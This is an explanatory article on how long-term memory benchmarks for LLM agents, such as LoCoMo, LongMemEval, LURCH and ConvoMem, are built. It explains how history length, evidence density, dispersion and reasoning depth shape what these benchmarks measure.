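# Benchmarks for long-term memory in LLM agents: how history length and evidence density change what is measured

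## What long-term memory benchmarks test

A long-term memory benchmark tests whether an AI system can use information it received much earlier. Researchers give the system a long record of conversations or actions, called the *history*, and then ask it questions that depend on that record. A *session* is one continuous conversation or task run within the history, and a question's *evidence* is the set of passages the system needs to answer it. The rest of the history, usually most of it, is irrelevant to the question and makes the evidence harder to find.

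Long-term memory benchmarks test systems built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that generate text in response to text. Many of these systems are agents, which combine an LLM with tools and work through a task over many steps. The LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs from earlier calls must be in the text it receives. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) names this statelessness as a main reason that agents came to need memory.

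Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. The *context window* is the most text a model can take in at once. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) puts the windows of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and those of Gemini 2.0 Pro and the GPT-4.1 series at more than a million. The history of an assistant in daily use, or of an agent that logs every tool output, can outgrow even the larger windows, and then the oldest material drops out. A *memory system* is software that works around this limit by storing parts of the history outside the model and retrieving some of them when a question comes.

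### One fact, four stages

In one example from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user chatting about audiobooks mentions listening to them on the daily commute, which takes 45 minutes each way. Many sessions later, the user asks how long the commute is.

During the audiobook chat, the system selects what to store. It can store the whole session, a single round (one user message and one reply), or a short fact such as "commute takes 45 minutes each way". If it stores only "user enjoys audiobooks", no later stage can recover the commute time.

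Next the system stores the item, normally with a date and a key, which is the text that later searches will match against. Storing can also include later updates, such as merging the item with other notes or replacing it when the user changes jobs.

When a user asks "How long is my commute to work?", the system turns the question into a search and retrieves the few stored notes that match best. If there are dozens of notes about trains, traffic and holidays, the search can miss the one with the answer.

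The *answering model*, the language model that writes the reply, then gets the question and the retrieved items. Even when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the sessions that contained the evidence, its accuracy varied by as much as ten percentage points depending on the layout of the material and the reading instructions. A *judge*, usually another language model, marks the reply against the answer key.

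Wu and colleagues count three stages because they combine writing and storing into one step, indexing. Their August 2024 trial of two commercial assistants gives a reason to separate the two. Coze often failed to write facts that users had mentioned only indirectly, while ChatGPT failed to store important details because it tended to overwrite them as the chat went on. Both failures lead to the same wrong answer, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one occurred.

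### Reading everything at once or storing it first

Two tests can use the same history and questions but measure different abilities. In a long-context test, the model reads the whole history and the question together in one pass. In a memory test, the history arrives in pieces, and the system must select what to store from each piece before it receives the question. If the question is about a duration, a long-context model can look for one in the history. A memory system processing a chat about audiobooks must keep or discard a mention of 45 minutes with no indication that it will be needed later.

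Hu and colleagues consider the difference fundamental. They see memory as a compressed and distilled version of the past, so a dataset that presents everything in one block cannot test it. This is somewhat too strong, since a memory system need not compress anything. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, ran eleven memory methods under common settings and measured how much each one compressed material from LongMemEval. Plain search indices, which keep the text word for word, had a compression ratio of 1.00, while a method that distils experience into bundles of skills reached 12.50. With a verbatim index, almost all the selection happens at retrieval. Both runs still test memory because each method stores the material before it receives the question.

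The same dataset can test either long-context processing or long-term memory, depending on whether the model receives the text all at once or in pieces. To build MemoryAgentBench, Hu and colleagues split long-context datasets (novels, collections of documents, thousands of labelled sentences) into chunks and fed the chunks to agents in order, as turns of a conversation.

In a 2024 trial, Wu and colleagues compared reading a complete chat history with relying on saved memories, using 97 questions and short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it read the complete history. ChatGPT, using the same model but relying on its saved memories, answered 58% correctly. Both the model and the product are now old, so these figures don't show how well today's assistants perform, but the gap shows how much accuracy can depend solely on how the model receives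 the history.

Some recent experiments test agents that don't have to take in the whole history in one pass or save anything beforehand. In *MemoryTax* (2026), memory systems store a LoCoMo conversation in advance, while coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code get the same conversation as a file and already know the question when they open it. The agents' scores therefore measure how well they search a file. The file also includes captions for the conversation's images, which the memory systems do not receive, so the two groups work from slightly different histories.

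### LoCoMo

Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems from 2023 to 2026 and found that two datasets, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, made up 62% of benchmark use. Most later benchmarks borrow from their designs or deliberately depart from them.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built LoCoMo from long conversations between two fictional people. An LLM played each speaker, starting from a persona (a few statements about who the speaker is) and a temporal event graph (a dated sequence of life events with causal links between them). The speakers chatted over many sessions, mentioned events from their graphs, and shared and reacted to images, while a memory module supplied each of them with relevant parts of the earlier conversation. Human annotators then edited the conversations for consistency and checked them against the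 event graphs.

The dataset supports three tasks, namely question answering, summarising the events, and generating dialogue with images. Work on memory systems mostly uses the question answering, which has five types:

- Single-hop questions need one passage.
- Multi-hop questions need several passages together.
- Temporal questions turn on dates and order.
- Open-domain questions need common sense or world knowledge on top of the conversation.
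- Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, and the right response is to recognise this.

Secondary sources disagree widely about LoCoMo's size because two versions exist. The February 2024 preprint gives an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation, over up to 35 sessions, and the first data release contained 50 conversations without the questions. In *Evaluation Benchmark Details*, a thread on the project's GitHub page, praeclarumjj3 (2024) asked for the missing questions and answers. Maharana replied that the team had kept only the longest of the 50 conversations and released those with annotations, to match the ACL 2024 version of the paper. That release has ten conversations, which average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses these figures.

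LoCoMo's question count also depends on whether it refers to the original 50 conversations or the released ten. Wu and colleagues, in a table of earlier benchmarks, list LoCoMo with 7,512 questions, about 10,000 tokens and 1,000 sessions. This row describes the original 50, because ten conversations of at most 32 sessions each cannot contain 1,000 sessions. The released version, which is the one in use today, has ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each and 1,986 questions. Some counts give 1,540 questions because they leave out the 446 adversarial ones, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains.

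This explanation does not account for the figure in *Mem0* (2025), the paper on a widely used memory system, which reports that the same ten conversations average 26,000 tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, and a count can include or omit speaker names, dates and image captions, but it is unclear which of these accounts for the extra 10,000 tokens.

The old numbers also continue to appear, perhaps because the project page for *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* still shows them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns with roughly 200 questions each, or about 10,000 questions in total, which is more than either version has.

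Leaving out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which reduces the total from 1,986 to 1,540, affects what the test measures. *Mem0* omits them because they came without reference answers, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* omits them because most of the systems it compares don't support them. Without these questions, a system loses few points for inventing an answer whenever it finds nothing. The remaining 1,540 also have unreliable scoring, since penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, counted 99 errors in their answer key.

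### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks because many used conversations between two people, although the product being tested is usually an assistant that talks with one user. They also said that none of these benchmarks, including LoCoMo, tested whether a system remembers what the assistant said or detects that a fact about the user has changed.

The team began with a list of 164 user attributes, such as occupation, pets and travel habits. For each attribute, an LLM wrote a long paragraph of invented personal background and proposed questions about it. Most of the questions were poor, so the team kept around 5% of the roughly 1,000 generated for each question type and rewrote most of those by hand.

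The annotators then split each answer into separate evidence statements. Two LLMs, one playing the user and the other the assistant, generated a chat around each statement. The LLM playing the user was told to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has bought a car asks about insurance without announcing the purchase. The annotators checked every chat and edited about 70% of them.

At the end of this process stand 500 questions that cover five abilities.

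| Ability | What the question needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | A detail that the user or the assistant mentioned | The restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended |
| Multi-session reasoning | Details from two or more sessions | How many instruments the user owns, when four chats mention one each |
| Knowledge updates | The latest state of something that has changed | The most recent family trip, which was to Paris and not Hawaii |
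| Temporal reasoning | Dates in the text or on the sessions | Months since the last museum visit with a friend |
| Abstention | Recognising that the history holds no answer | How many fish are in a 30-gallon tank the user never mentioned |

The benchmark sorts its questions into seven types. Three of them test information extraction, covering facts from the user, facts from the assistant, and preferences that should shape a recommendation. Multi-session and temporal questions each make up about 27% of the total. Only 30 of the 500 questions test abstention, and the team made them by adding a false premise to existing questions.

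Each test item is a tuple (S, q, t_q, a). S is a sequence of dated sessions (t₁, S₁), …, (t_N, S_N), q is a question with a date t_q later than t_N, and a is the answer, or a marking guide if the question is open-ended. The pipeline builds S by shuffling the evidence sessions, at most six, among unrelated sessions, called *filler*. Half of the filler is simulated chats about other attributes, a quarter comes from ShareGPT, and a quarter comes from UltraChat. The last two are public collections of chats with AI models. Annotators set the dates by hand for questions that depend on them. For other questions, the pipeline assigns the sessions random dates in May 2023.

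Since the filler is separate from the evidence, the history can be any length. Wu and colleagues published two standard versions with the same 500 questions. Each history has about 115,000 tokens in 40 to 50 sessions in LongMemEval-S, and about 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions in LongMemEval-M. According to the *LongMemEval* README (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the S version fits a 128,000-token window and the M version is too long for a long-context test. Wu and colleagues released a cleaned set of histories in September 2025 after finding sessions that interfered with the correct answers, so scores from before and after that date may not be based on the same text.

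Penfieldlabs argues that LongMemEval-S now tests context windows more than memory, because each history fits in a modern model's context window. This is true when the whole history is placed in the prompt. A system that receives the history session by session must still store information before it receives the question. At this length, though, letting the model read the whole history is a simple alternative to using a memory system.

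LoCoMo and LongMemEval also differ in how questions relate to histories. LoCoMo has about 200 questions per conversation, so a system builds only ten memory stores, from about 160,000 tokens in total, and a passage that is irrelevant to one question can be evidence for another. LongMemEval gives each question its own history, so a full run of the S version requires 500 stores built from 57.5 million tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the one question asked about each history. To reduce this processing, Hu and colleagues rebuilt the material as five long dialogues of about 355,000 tokens, with 300 questions in total.

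### From needle tests to memory benchmarks

LongMemEval's design derives from the needle-in-a-haystack test of 2023, in which Greg Kamradt hid a short statement in a long document and asked a model to retrieve it. RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, made such tests harder by hiding several needles at once and adding tasks that require a model to trace or count items across the text. Both are long-context tests, and Hu and colleagues class RULER as a static benchmark, which a model reads in a single pass. LongMemEval kept the haystack of text but dated its contents and delivered them one session at a time. LoCoMo grew out of research on open-ended dialogue, where earlier datasets had stopped at about five sessions. Each of its conversations follows a continuous story, so lengthening one requires inventing more events in the speakers' lives.

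The table below compares the two with four other benchmarks. MemoryBank is an early collection of chats with an assistant, and DialSim has a model play a character from a television show. The token and question counts for both come from Wu and colleagues. *Beyond a Million Tokens* introduced BEAM, which extends generated conversations to 10 million tokens. The newest designs move away from chat. LongMemEval-V2, from May 2026, tests the memory of agents at work.

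| Benchmark | Tokens per history | Time span | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank (2024) | about 5,000 | several days | Chats between 15 users and an assistant | 194 |
| LoCoMo, preprint version (2024) | about 9,000 | several months | 50 conversations between two fictional people | 7,512 |
| LoCoMo, released version (2024) | about 16,000 | several months | The ten longest of those conversations | 1,986 (1,540 without adversarial) |
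| DialSim (2024) | about 350,000 | several seasons of a series | Television dialogue | about 1 million |
| LongMemEval-S (2025) | about 115,000 | one month by default, longer where a question fixes dates | Chats between a user and an assistant, with filler | 500 |
| LongMemEval-M (2025) | about 1.5 million | as for S | As for S, with more filler | the same 500 |
| MemoryAgentBench (2025) | 103,000 to 1.44 million | mostly none; the chunks have an order but no dates | Novels, documents, labelled sentences and chats, in chunks | 2,071 |
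| BEAM (2026) | up to 10 million | varies by conversation | 100 generated conversations on varied topics | 2,000 |

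## Measuring history length, evidence density and evidence spread

LongMemEval-S and a newer benchmark, UTILMEM, have histories of almost the same length, but UTILMEM questions typically need evidence from more sessions. Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026), in *UTILMEM*, report average lengths of 122,000 and 120,000 tokens, respectively. The median LongMemEval-S question needs evidence from two sessions. UTILMEM questions call for long answers such as study guides and financial plans, and the median ranges from three to six sessions across its five subject areas.

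The eight quantities below measure history length, evidence density and evidence spread. Some are the same for every question about a given history, while others vary by question, so a designer should report the median and range of those that vary across the question set.

| Quantity | Definition | Property of |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Length of the history, with the name of the tokenizer | the history |
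| Sessions | Number of separate conversations or task runs | the history |
| Calendar span | Days from the first dated event to the last | the history |
| Event density | Recorded events per day of the calendar span | the history |
| Evidence count | Separate passages, events or sessions that the question needs | the question |
| Evidence density | Evidence tokens divided by history tokens | the question |
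| Dispersion | Share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence | the question |
| Reasoning depth | Longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer | the question |

### Tokens, sessions and days

A token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured several sets of training data with two tokenizers. In one set, the average sample had 69,699 tokens with the Qwen tokenizer and 78,131 with the Llama tokenizer, 12% more. In another set, the Llama count was 3% lower. A history that is 120,000 tokens long with one model's tokenizer could therefore fit in that model's 128,000-token window but overflow another model's window of the same size.

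The session count is the number of pieces the history is divided into. UTILMEM has roughly 60 to 70 sessions per history, compared with 40 to 50 in LongMemEval-S, so its sessions are shorter on average.

Neither figure measures how much time the history covers. By default, LongMemEval's sessions all fall within one month, or about 1.5 sessions a day in the S version and 16 a day in the M version. The longer history therefore describes a busier month rather than a longer period of the user's life. Sessions per day is only a rough substitute for event density, because one session can mention several events or none. Designers who generate the events first can count them directly, as in LifeBench, which simulates a person's life event by event.

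### How much evidence a question needs

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers were grouping very different tasks together because their inputs were equally long. It proposed also describing tasks by *scope*, which is how much information the task requires, and *dispersion*, which is how hard that information is to find. For example, a question about New York City's population needs one short passage of the city's Wikipedia article. A question about the number of syllables in the article needs the whole text, although none of it is hard to find. Goldman and colleagues deliberately gave no formulas, and they placed existing benchmarks on the two scales by their own judgement.

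In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) quantified the two properties and added a third measure, reasoning depth. They measured all three on LURCH, a question-answering benchmark they built for long-context models.

Take a history of L tokens with N separate pieces of evidence, where piece i runs from token aᵢ to token bᵢ. Pieces that touch or overlap count as one. The total number of evidence tokens, E, is the sum of the lengths of the pieces:

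E = (b₁ − a₁ + 1) + (b₂ − a₂ + 1) + … + (b_N − a_N + 1)

Evidence density is the share of the history that this evidence takes up:

evidence density = E / L

Qin and colleagues call this ratio "evidence scope". Suppose the same question, with the same 900 tokens of evidence, is asked over histories of different lengths. The density is 9% in a history of 10,000 tokens, 0.78% at 115,000 tokens and 0.06% at 1.5 million (the lengths of the two LongMemEval versions), and 0.025% at 3.66 million.

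Evidence density also depends on what counts as evidence. In LongMemEval's commute example, the user gives the travel time in one sentence of perhaps 20 tokens, inside a session of about 2,500. Counting only the sentence gives a density of 0.02% in the S version, while counting the whole session gives 2.2%. Qing and colleagues count whole sessions and find 4,000 to 10,000 evidence tokens per question in four of UTILMEM's subject areas and 46,000 in the fifth, which uses long company filings. Qin and colleagues count paragraphs and tables. Densities from different benchmarks are comparable only if their designers used the same unit.

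A designer can also test whether a question needs all the evidence listed for it. For UTILMEM, a model answered each candidate question with all the evidence sessions, with some of them removed, and with about half of them removed. The team kept a question only if two judges both found that the answer got worse at each step. As Qing and colleagues acknowledge, this shows that the answer depends on the evidence as a whole but doesn't prove that every session is necessary.

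### How far apart the evidence lies

To calculate dispersion, Qin and colleagues first take the evidence span H, which runs from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last:

H = b_N − a₁ + 1

They then divide the irrelevant tokens inside the span by all the irrelevant tokens in the history:

dispersion = (H − E) / (L − E)

Dispersion is 0 when all the evidence is in one block and 1 when the evidence starts at the first token of the history and ends at the last.

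The table below applies the formula to two versions of a 115,000-token history, each with three evidence passages of 300 tokens. In the clustered version, the passages are 500 tokens apart. In the spread version, one is near the beginning, one in the middle and one near the end. Evidence density is 0.78% in both.

| | Clustered | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| First passage starts at token | 60,000 | 5,000 |
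| Last passage ends at token | 61,899 | 109,999 |
| Evidence span, H | 1,900 | 105,000 |
| Irrelevant tokens inside the span, H − E | 1,000 | 104,100 |
| Irrelevant tokens in the history, L − E | 114,100 | 114,100 |
| Dispersion | 0.009 | 0.91 |

The span depends only on the outermost passages, so moving the middle passage closer to either end leaves the dispersion at 0.91. A question with nine facts in the first session and one in the last can therefore have the same dispersion as a question with ten evenly spaced facts.

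Dispersion also depends on where the filler is placed. If a designer extends the spread version to 1.5 million tokens by scattering filler evenly through it, the dispersion stays near 0.91. If all the filler goes after the last passage, the dispersion drops to 0.07, although the number of tokens between the passages has not changed.

Chen and colleagues measure spread in chunks of up to 1,200 characters. They take the distance between the first and last chunks that contain evidence and divide it by the largest distance possible in that document. Designers of memory benchmarks can do the same with sessions. If the evidence is in sessions 3, 20 and 41 of a 45-session history, the spread is (41 − 3) / (45 − 1), or 0.86.

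For a memory system, sessions are probably a more useful unit than tokens for measuring evidence spread. A system that retrieves whole sessions gets everything in a session at once and never reads the text between two retrieved sessions. Distance in tokens matters more for a model that reads the entire history. If a question depends on dates, the designer should also report how many days separate the first and last pieces of evidence, since two passages 50,000 tokens apart may come from the same afternoon or from different months.

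### How many steps the reasoning takes

Qin and colleagues measure reasoning depth by representing the steps from evidence to answer as a graph without loops. Each node is one operation, such as looking up a fact or comparing two dates, and each arrow leads to an operation that uses the result. The depth is the number of nodes on the longest path to the answer.

One of the paper's examples asks which of two films, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*, came out first. The two release years can be looked up independently, but the comparison needs both, so the depth is 2. By the same rule, a LongMemEval question that requires counting instruments mentioned in four chats has an evidence count of 4 and a depth of 2. A user might instead ask which restaurant the assistant recommended in the city they visited after Rome. The system has to find the date of the Rome trip, then the next city, then the restaurant,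 so this question has a depth of 3 even though it needs fewer pieces of evidence.

Chen and colleagues also report a depth, but theirs counts the reasoning steps written out in an answer. A correct answer with no intermediate reasoning has a depth of 1, however hard the question was, so their measure isn't a substitute for the depth of a benchmark question. In their data, depth had almost no correlation with the number of evidence passages (0.07), which is a good reason to report the two separately.

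### Three ways that evidence density can change

In LURCH, questions with a higher evidence density (E / L) received lower scores, even though adding filler lowers the density and is supposed to make questions harder. This is because density can change for several reasons, which affect difficulty in different ways.

Suppose a question needs one fact, which takes up 300 tokens of a 115,000-token history. The designer can add filler, require more facts, or repeat the same fact. In the last two cases, the new passages replace filler, so the history stays the same length.

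| Change | Evidence tokens | History tokens | Density | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 115,000 | 0.26% | – |
| Add filler | 300 | 1,500,000 | 0.02% | Harder, because there is more to search through |
| Require two more facts | 900 | 115,000 | 0.78% | Harder, because the system must find and combine all three |
| State the same fact twice more | 900 | 115,000 | 0.78% | Usually easier, because any one of the three passages is enough |

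Requiring three facts and repeating one fact three times give the same evidence density, but the first makes retrieval harder and the second makes it easier. If a memory system has a 90% chance of retrieving any given passage, independently of the others, it finds all three required facts 73% of the time (0.9³) and at least one of three copies 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). Real systems tend to miss similar passages together, so repetition helps less in practice, but it still helps.

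Goldman and colleagues already distinguished these cases. For them, scope is the absolute amount of information a question needs, so it rises when the question needs more facts and stays the same when the designer adds filler. Dispersion depends on more than position, because information is also harder to find when it is obscurely worded, surrounded by more irrelevant text, or stated in fewer places. Filler therefore raises dispersion, and repetition lowers it. The LURCH formulas are easier to calculate, but they do not distinguish a required fact from a repeated one.

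People often repeat themselves in natural conversation, and annotators can miss the repetitions. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that its memory system answered 12% to 20% of LoCoMo questions correctly without retrieving any of the sessions marked as evidence. For a question about one speaker's identity, the annotators had marked only the first session, but the speaker mentions their identity again in later ones. The published evidence for such a question is incomplete, so the question is easier than its evidence density suggests.

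Repetition helps less once the fact is already in the model's input. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this reading stage separately in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They asked four small models about fictional events, which the models could not know from training, and gave them up to five documents that each supported the answer. Compared with a single document, five exact copies or five paraphrases changed accuracy very little, while five documents in different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points.

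Some of that gain may come from including one clear document rather than from repetition. With a single encyclopedia-style document, the same models answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly, close to the 77% to 88% they reached with all five genres, though the two sets of questions were partly different. Either way, a fact that appears several times in different words is easier to recover than one that appears once, so a benchmark should report both its evidence density and the number of times each required fact appears.

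### What LURCH found

For LURCH, Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17, all with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They left out tasks that mainly require finding a single fact, as well as questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the context. Three sources, covering financial reports, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, supply 71% of the questions. LongMemEval supplies 226, or about 3%. The models read every context in full, so LURCH tests long-context processing, not memory systems.

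The median context has 103,000 tokens, and the median evidence density is 0.66%. The evidence forms a single block in 11% of the questions, and the median dispersion among the rest is 0.39. About two thirds of the questions need at least two dependent steps.

Some of the sources already had their evidence marked. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected passages, and the team extended each one to the full paragraph or table. The team kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from this evidence alone in all three attempts, so the evidence is probably sufficient. But the extended passages include text that the answer doesn't need, so the evidence densities are probably too high.

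Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B) answered each question three times. Qin and colleagues then fitted a regression to the average scores:

expected score = σ(α_task + α_model + β₁·length + β₂·density + β₃·dispersion + β₄·depth)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. The α terms account for some tasks being harder and some models being better. The four properties enter as logarithms, rescaled so that their coefficients are comparable. A negative β means that scores fall as the corresponding property rises and the other three stay the same.

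The table gives the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when a property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its task.

| Property | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Evidence density | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

All four associations are negative, and none of the intervals includes zero. The differences are only one to two points, although Qin and colleagues describe the new properties as strongly correlated with performance. Adding density, dispersion and depth to a regression that already includes task, model and length reduces its prediction error by 0.58%. The new properties matter about as much as length in this range, and neither they nor length explain much of the variation in scores.

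Three models scored lower on questions with denser evidence, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher. This may be because density can be high either when a question needs more facts or when the same facts come with more supporting text.

A further regression tests whether length lowers scores more when the evidence is widely spread. It adds the term γ·length·dispersion, so the slope for length becomes β₁ + γ·dispersion. Moving from shorter to longer contexts lowers the predicted score by 1.13 points at low dispersion (the 25th percentile) and by 2.01 points at high dispersion (the 75th percentile). The difference is 0.88 points, with a confidence interval of 0.32 to 1.45. Evidence density shows a similar pattern, with drops of 0.75 and 1.64 points. For reasoning depth, the difference could be zero.

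In their abstract, Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed. The direction of this result is well supported, but the gap is less than one point, which is too small to call sharp. The comparison also covers only the middle half of the lengths within each task, so little can be concluded from it about histories of a million tokens or more.

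Differences are larger when several properties are high together. Questions in the lowest third of their task for both density and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their task and model, while those in the highest third for both scored 2.9 points below it. Questions with high dispersion and high depth did worst, at 8.0 points below average, but 62% of these questions come from SciTrek, the set of questions about scientific papers. Without SciTrek, they scored 2.3 points below average.

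These findings are all associations, because Qin and colleagues did not vary the distance between pieces of evidence for the same question. Questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for some other reason. Experiments that keep the evidence fixed and add filler come closer to isolating a cause.

Another weakness of the depth figures is that language models drew the reasoning graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each produced a graph for every question. Their depths matched for 65.6% of questions and had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. Two people compared the graphs for 40 questions, including 20 where the two graphs differed in depth. One person found both graphs acceptable for 38 questions, and the other for 23. When they preferred one graph, it was usually Gemini's, so the team used only Gemini's graphs. Random measurement errors usually weaken associations, so the true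 link between depth and scores may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

### Whether evidence grows with length

A designer who doubles the length of a history can leave the evidence unchanged or write questions that need more of it. Chen and colleagues examined this in seven public datasets that developers use to train models on long documents. They took 1,000 samples from each, split the documents into chunks, and used a model to identify the passages each answer drew on.

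They summarise the result as the *evidence-length elasticity*, β, which is the slope of this line:

log(chunks with evidence) = constant + β · log(chunks in the document)

A β of 1 means that evidence grows in proportion to document length, and a β of 0 means that the amount of evidence doesn't change with length. Across the seven datasets together, β was 0.150, and the individual values ranged from −0.006 to 0.341. A tenfold increase in length therefore goes with only about 40% more evidence (10^0.150 ≈ 1.41), and the share of the document that is evidence falls to about a seventh of what it was. On average, only 12.1% of a document's chunks contained evidence for the answer.

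These figures describe training data, and a benchmark's designer can choose any elasticity. Between LongMemEval-S and LongMemEval-M it is zero, because both versions use the same questions and evidence. The choice makes a large difference at extreme lengths. If evidence tokens follow the same rule as chunks, the question that needs 900 tokens of evidence in a 10,000-token history would need about 1,900 in a 1.5-million-token history at an elasticity of 0.15, and 135,000 at an elasticity of 1. Answering a question that needs 135,000 tokens of evidence is closer to summarising the history than to recalling something from it.

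Writing a single question that covers much of a long text is hard. Chen and colleagues prompted a model to write questions that combine evidence from several places in a document. In the training set with one such question per document, the answers drew on only 10.2% of the chunks. When all the questions about a document, usually five, were put into one dialogue, the answers together drew on 51.9%. The number of questions per history therefore affects how much of it a benchmark tests, and LoCoMo can test far more of each history than LongMemEval does.

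## Choosing a moderate or an extreme history length

A designer can place the same question in a history of 100,000 tokens or 10 million. A moderate history, up to a few hundred thousand tokens, fits in the context window of many current models. The designer can therefore compare memory systems against a *full-context baseline*, in which the model reads the whole history with no memory system. An extreme history exceeds the answering model's window, so the system has to store material and select from it.

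People can also check a moderate history more thoroughly. At 250 words a minute, reading 115,000 tokens takes about six hours, and reading 10 million takes about 500 hours. Wu and colleagues spent roughly 400 hours building all of LongMemEval, which is less time than it would take to read a single 10-million-token history.

One check in *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) works only at moderate history length. Yadav's company sells the MemStrata memory system, which answered all 500 LongMemEval-S questions. A judge marked the answers once against the answer key alone and once with access to the full history, and 36 marks changed. Yadav could not repeat this on LongMemEval-M because its histories are longer than the judge can read.

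The weakness of a moderate history is that a strong model may succeed by reading all of it. Full-context scores on LongMemEval-S have risen quickly. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 60.6%, compared with 87.0% when it received only the evidence sessions. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports 82.4% for GPT-5-mini, and Yadav measured 92.8% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run locally. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough.

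With the same Qwen model, MemStrata scored 92.6% while giving it about 22% of the history's tokens. At this length, a good memory system can save tokens but has almost no room to improve accuracy. The room for improvement depends on the answering model, since GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2% when it read the same histories in full.

### ConvoMem and the first 150 conversations

In *Convomem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) asked how long a history must be before an assistant needs retrieval. Their benchmark, ConvoMem, has 75,336 questions of six types: facts from the user, facts from the assistant, facts that change, preferences, abstention, and implicit connections. In one implicit connection, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks for weekend ideas.

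Language models first generated personas of office workers, then scenarios for each persona, then a question with its answer and evidence messages. They then embedded the evidence in conversations of 80 to 120 messages. The same pipeline wrote the filler, so that a system couldn't recognise the evidence by its style. Each question needs one to six evidence messages, and about half need only one.

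A question passed validation only if small models answered it correctly from the evidence several times in a row and could not answer it when any evidence conversation was missing. Fewer than 5% of the candidates passed every check.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested histories of 2 to 300 conversations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro for the full-context runs and Mem0 as the memory system. Mem0 extracts short facts and retrieves some of them for each question.

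| Questions | Full context | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| User facts, shortest histories | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| User facts, 300 conversations, one piece of evidence | 84% | 61% |
| User facts, 300 conversations, three pieces | 75% | 38% |
| User facts, 300 conversations, six pieces | 83% | 25% |
| Preferences, across all lengths | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Implicit connections, across all lengths | 63–82% | 25–45% |

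Evidence count affected Mem0's score more than history length did. Its score on user facts fell by about 16 points as the history grew from a few conversations to 300, and by a further 36 points when a question needed six pieces of evidence instead of one. The full-context model showed no such decline with evidence count. Most of the difference between Mem0 and the full-context model would not have appeared in a benchmark with only single-fact questions.

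At 300 conversations, a full-context answer took about 23 seconds and cost up to 95 times as much as one from Mem0, which answered in three to seven seconds at every length. Pakhomov and colleagues concluded that full context is best for roughly the first 30 conversations and workable up to about 150. Beyond about 300, they recommended retrieval despite its lower accuracy.

For histories of 150 to 300 conversations, they suggest a hybrid in which a model extracts relevant material from blocks of ten conversations and then answers from the extracts. How well the hybrid performs against full context also depends on how many pieces of evidence a question needs. On implicit connections at 300 conversations, the hybrid scored 70.8% against 63.5% for full context when the question needed one piece of evidence, but 57.7% against 65.5% when it needed two.

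### Whether the threshold still holds

The 150-conversation threshold depends on how much it costs and how long it takes to reread the history, and on how much accuracy the memory system loses. Window size did not set the threshold, because the Gemini 2.5 models already had windows of about a million tokens, so larger windows alone do not change it.

All of these have changed or can change. The threshold is based on a single memory system, Mem0, which loses a lot of information. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also tested Mem0 on LongMemEval-S, where it scored 49.0%, 33 points below GPT-5-mini reading the full history. MemStrata's result on the same questions shows that retrieval doesn't inherently cause a loss this large. A better memory system would lower the threshold, while cheaper or faster reading would raise it.

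The threshold is also hard to convert into tokens. The benchmark's comparison table lists histories of up to 3 million tokens, more than the Gemini models could read at once, so the 300-conversation histories in the full-context runs were probably much shorter. The paper's cost figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 300 conversations also differ, from $0.068 per answer in one comparison to $0.52 in another.

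The figure of 150 conversations should be treated as specific to Gemini 2.5 and Mem0 at 2025 prices. The more lasting finding is that reading the whole history is a strong alternative to a memory system at these lengths, so a benchmark with moderate histories should always include it.

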